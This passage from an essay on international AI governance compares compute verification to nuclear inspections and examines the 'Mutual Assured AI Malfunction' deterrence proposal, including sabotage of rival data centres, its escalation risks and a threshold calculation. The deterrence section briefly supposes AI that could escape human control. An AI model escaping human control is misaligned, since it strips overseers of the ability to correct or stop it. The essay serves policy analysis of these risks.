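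But the analogy is misleading in three ways. Shipping uranium to Russia reduced Iran's chance of building a bomb, but a state that gives up its chips after a training run keeps the model. The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so neither has ever had to open its whole civilian nuclear industry to inspectors. The danger from a fixed amount of plutonium changes slowly, while the same number of chips can do more each year as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations that use a given amount of compute. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build those systems.

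Nuclear experience is a fairly good guide to counting chips and limiting very large training runs, but a poor guide to showing that a data centre is civilian, because nuclear inspectors have a specific weapon to rule out and AI inspectors do not. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capability when a technology is this hard to inspect. For example, a government could object to an AI-run cyberattack without knowing which data centre it came from. This avoids exposing secrets, but governments can respond only after the harm is done.

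### Deterrence by sabotage

A more forceful approach relies on threats of sabotage instead of inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that major powers may soon deter each other this way. If one state seemed close to AI that would give it a decisive advantage or escape human control, its rivals could disable the project, first covertly or with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. States that expected this would hold back. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it is analysing a situation that may arise, not advocating attacks.

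An advantage of the idea is that it doesn't require states to trust each other or open their data centres. It also has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But these are discouraging examples of deterrence, since Iran later enriched uranium to 60% and North Korea built the bomb.

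According to the same work, such a system would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing. This is the hardest condition to meet, because each side would have to judge what a rival's chips were computing, whereas during the Cold War it had to recognise a nuclear attack. The evidence above suggests that it often couldn't make that judgment.

Mistakes are likely under the decision rule from the earlier discussion of trust. Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's breakthrough at 1,000, the chance that sabotage would work at 50%, and the harm to itself from attempting it at 20. It should then sabotage a project whenever its suspicion exceeds 4%. If it acted just above that threshold, it would attack an innocent project about 24 times out of 25. If it expected retaliation and put the harm to itself at 200, the threshold would rise to 40%.

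Critics doubt that governments can limit the harm from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. It adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

An attack can also destroy the evidence that governments need to assess later suspicions. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. Fear of attack would also discourage countries from disclosing their data centres, because a registry could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. That is a fair precedent, but each could still have retaliated after losing some bases, and a country with only a few large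 data centres might feel more exposed.

Baker and colleagues propose slower steps for ambiguous findings. A verifier would ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site, then seek more intrusive access. In an emergency, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A long pause could be very expensive, but the operator could switch the chips back on if the suspicion proved wrong.
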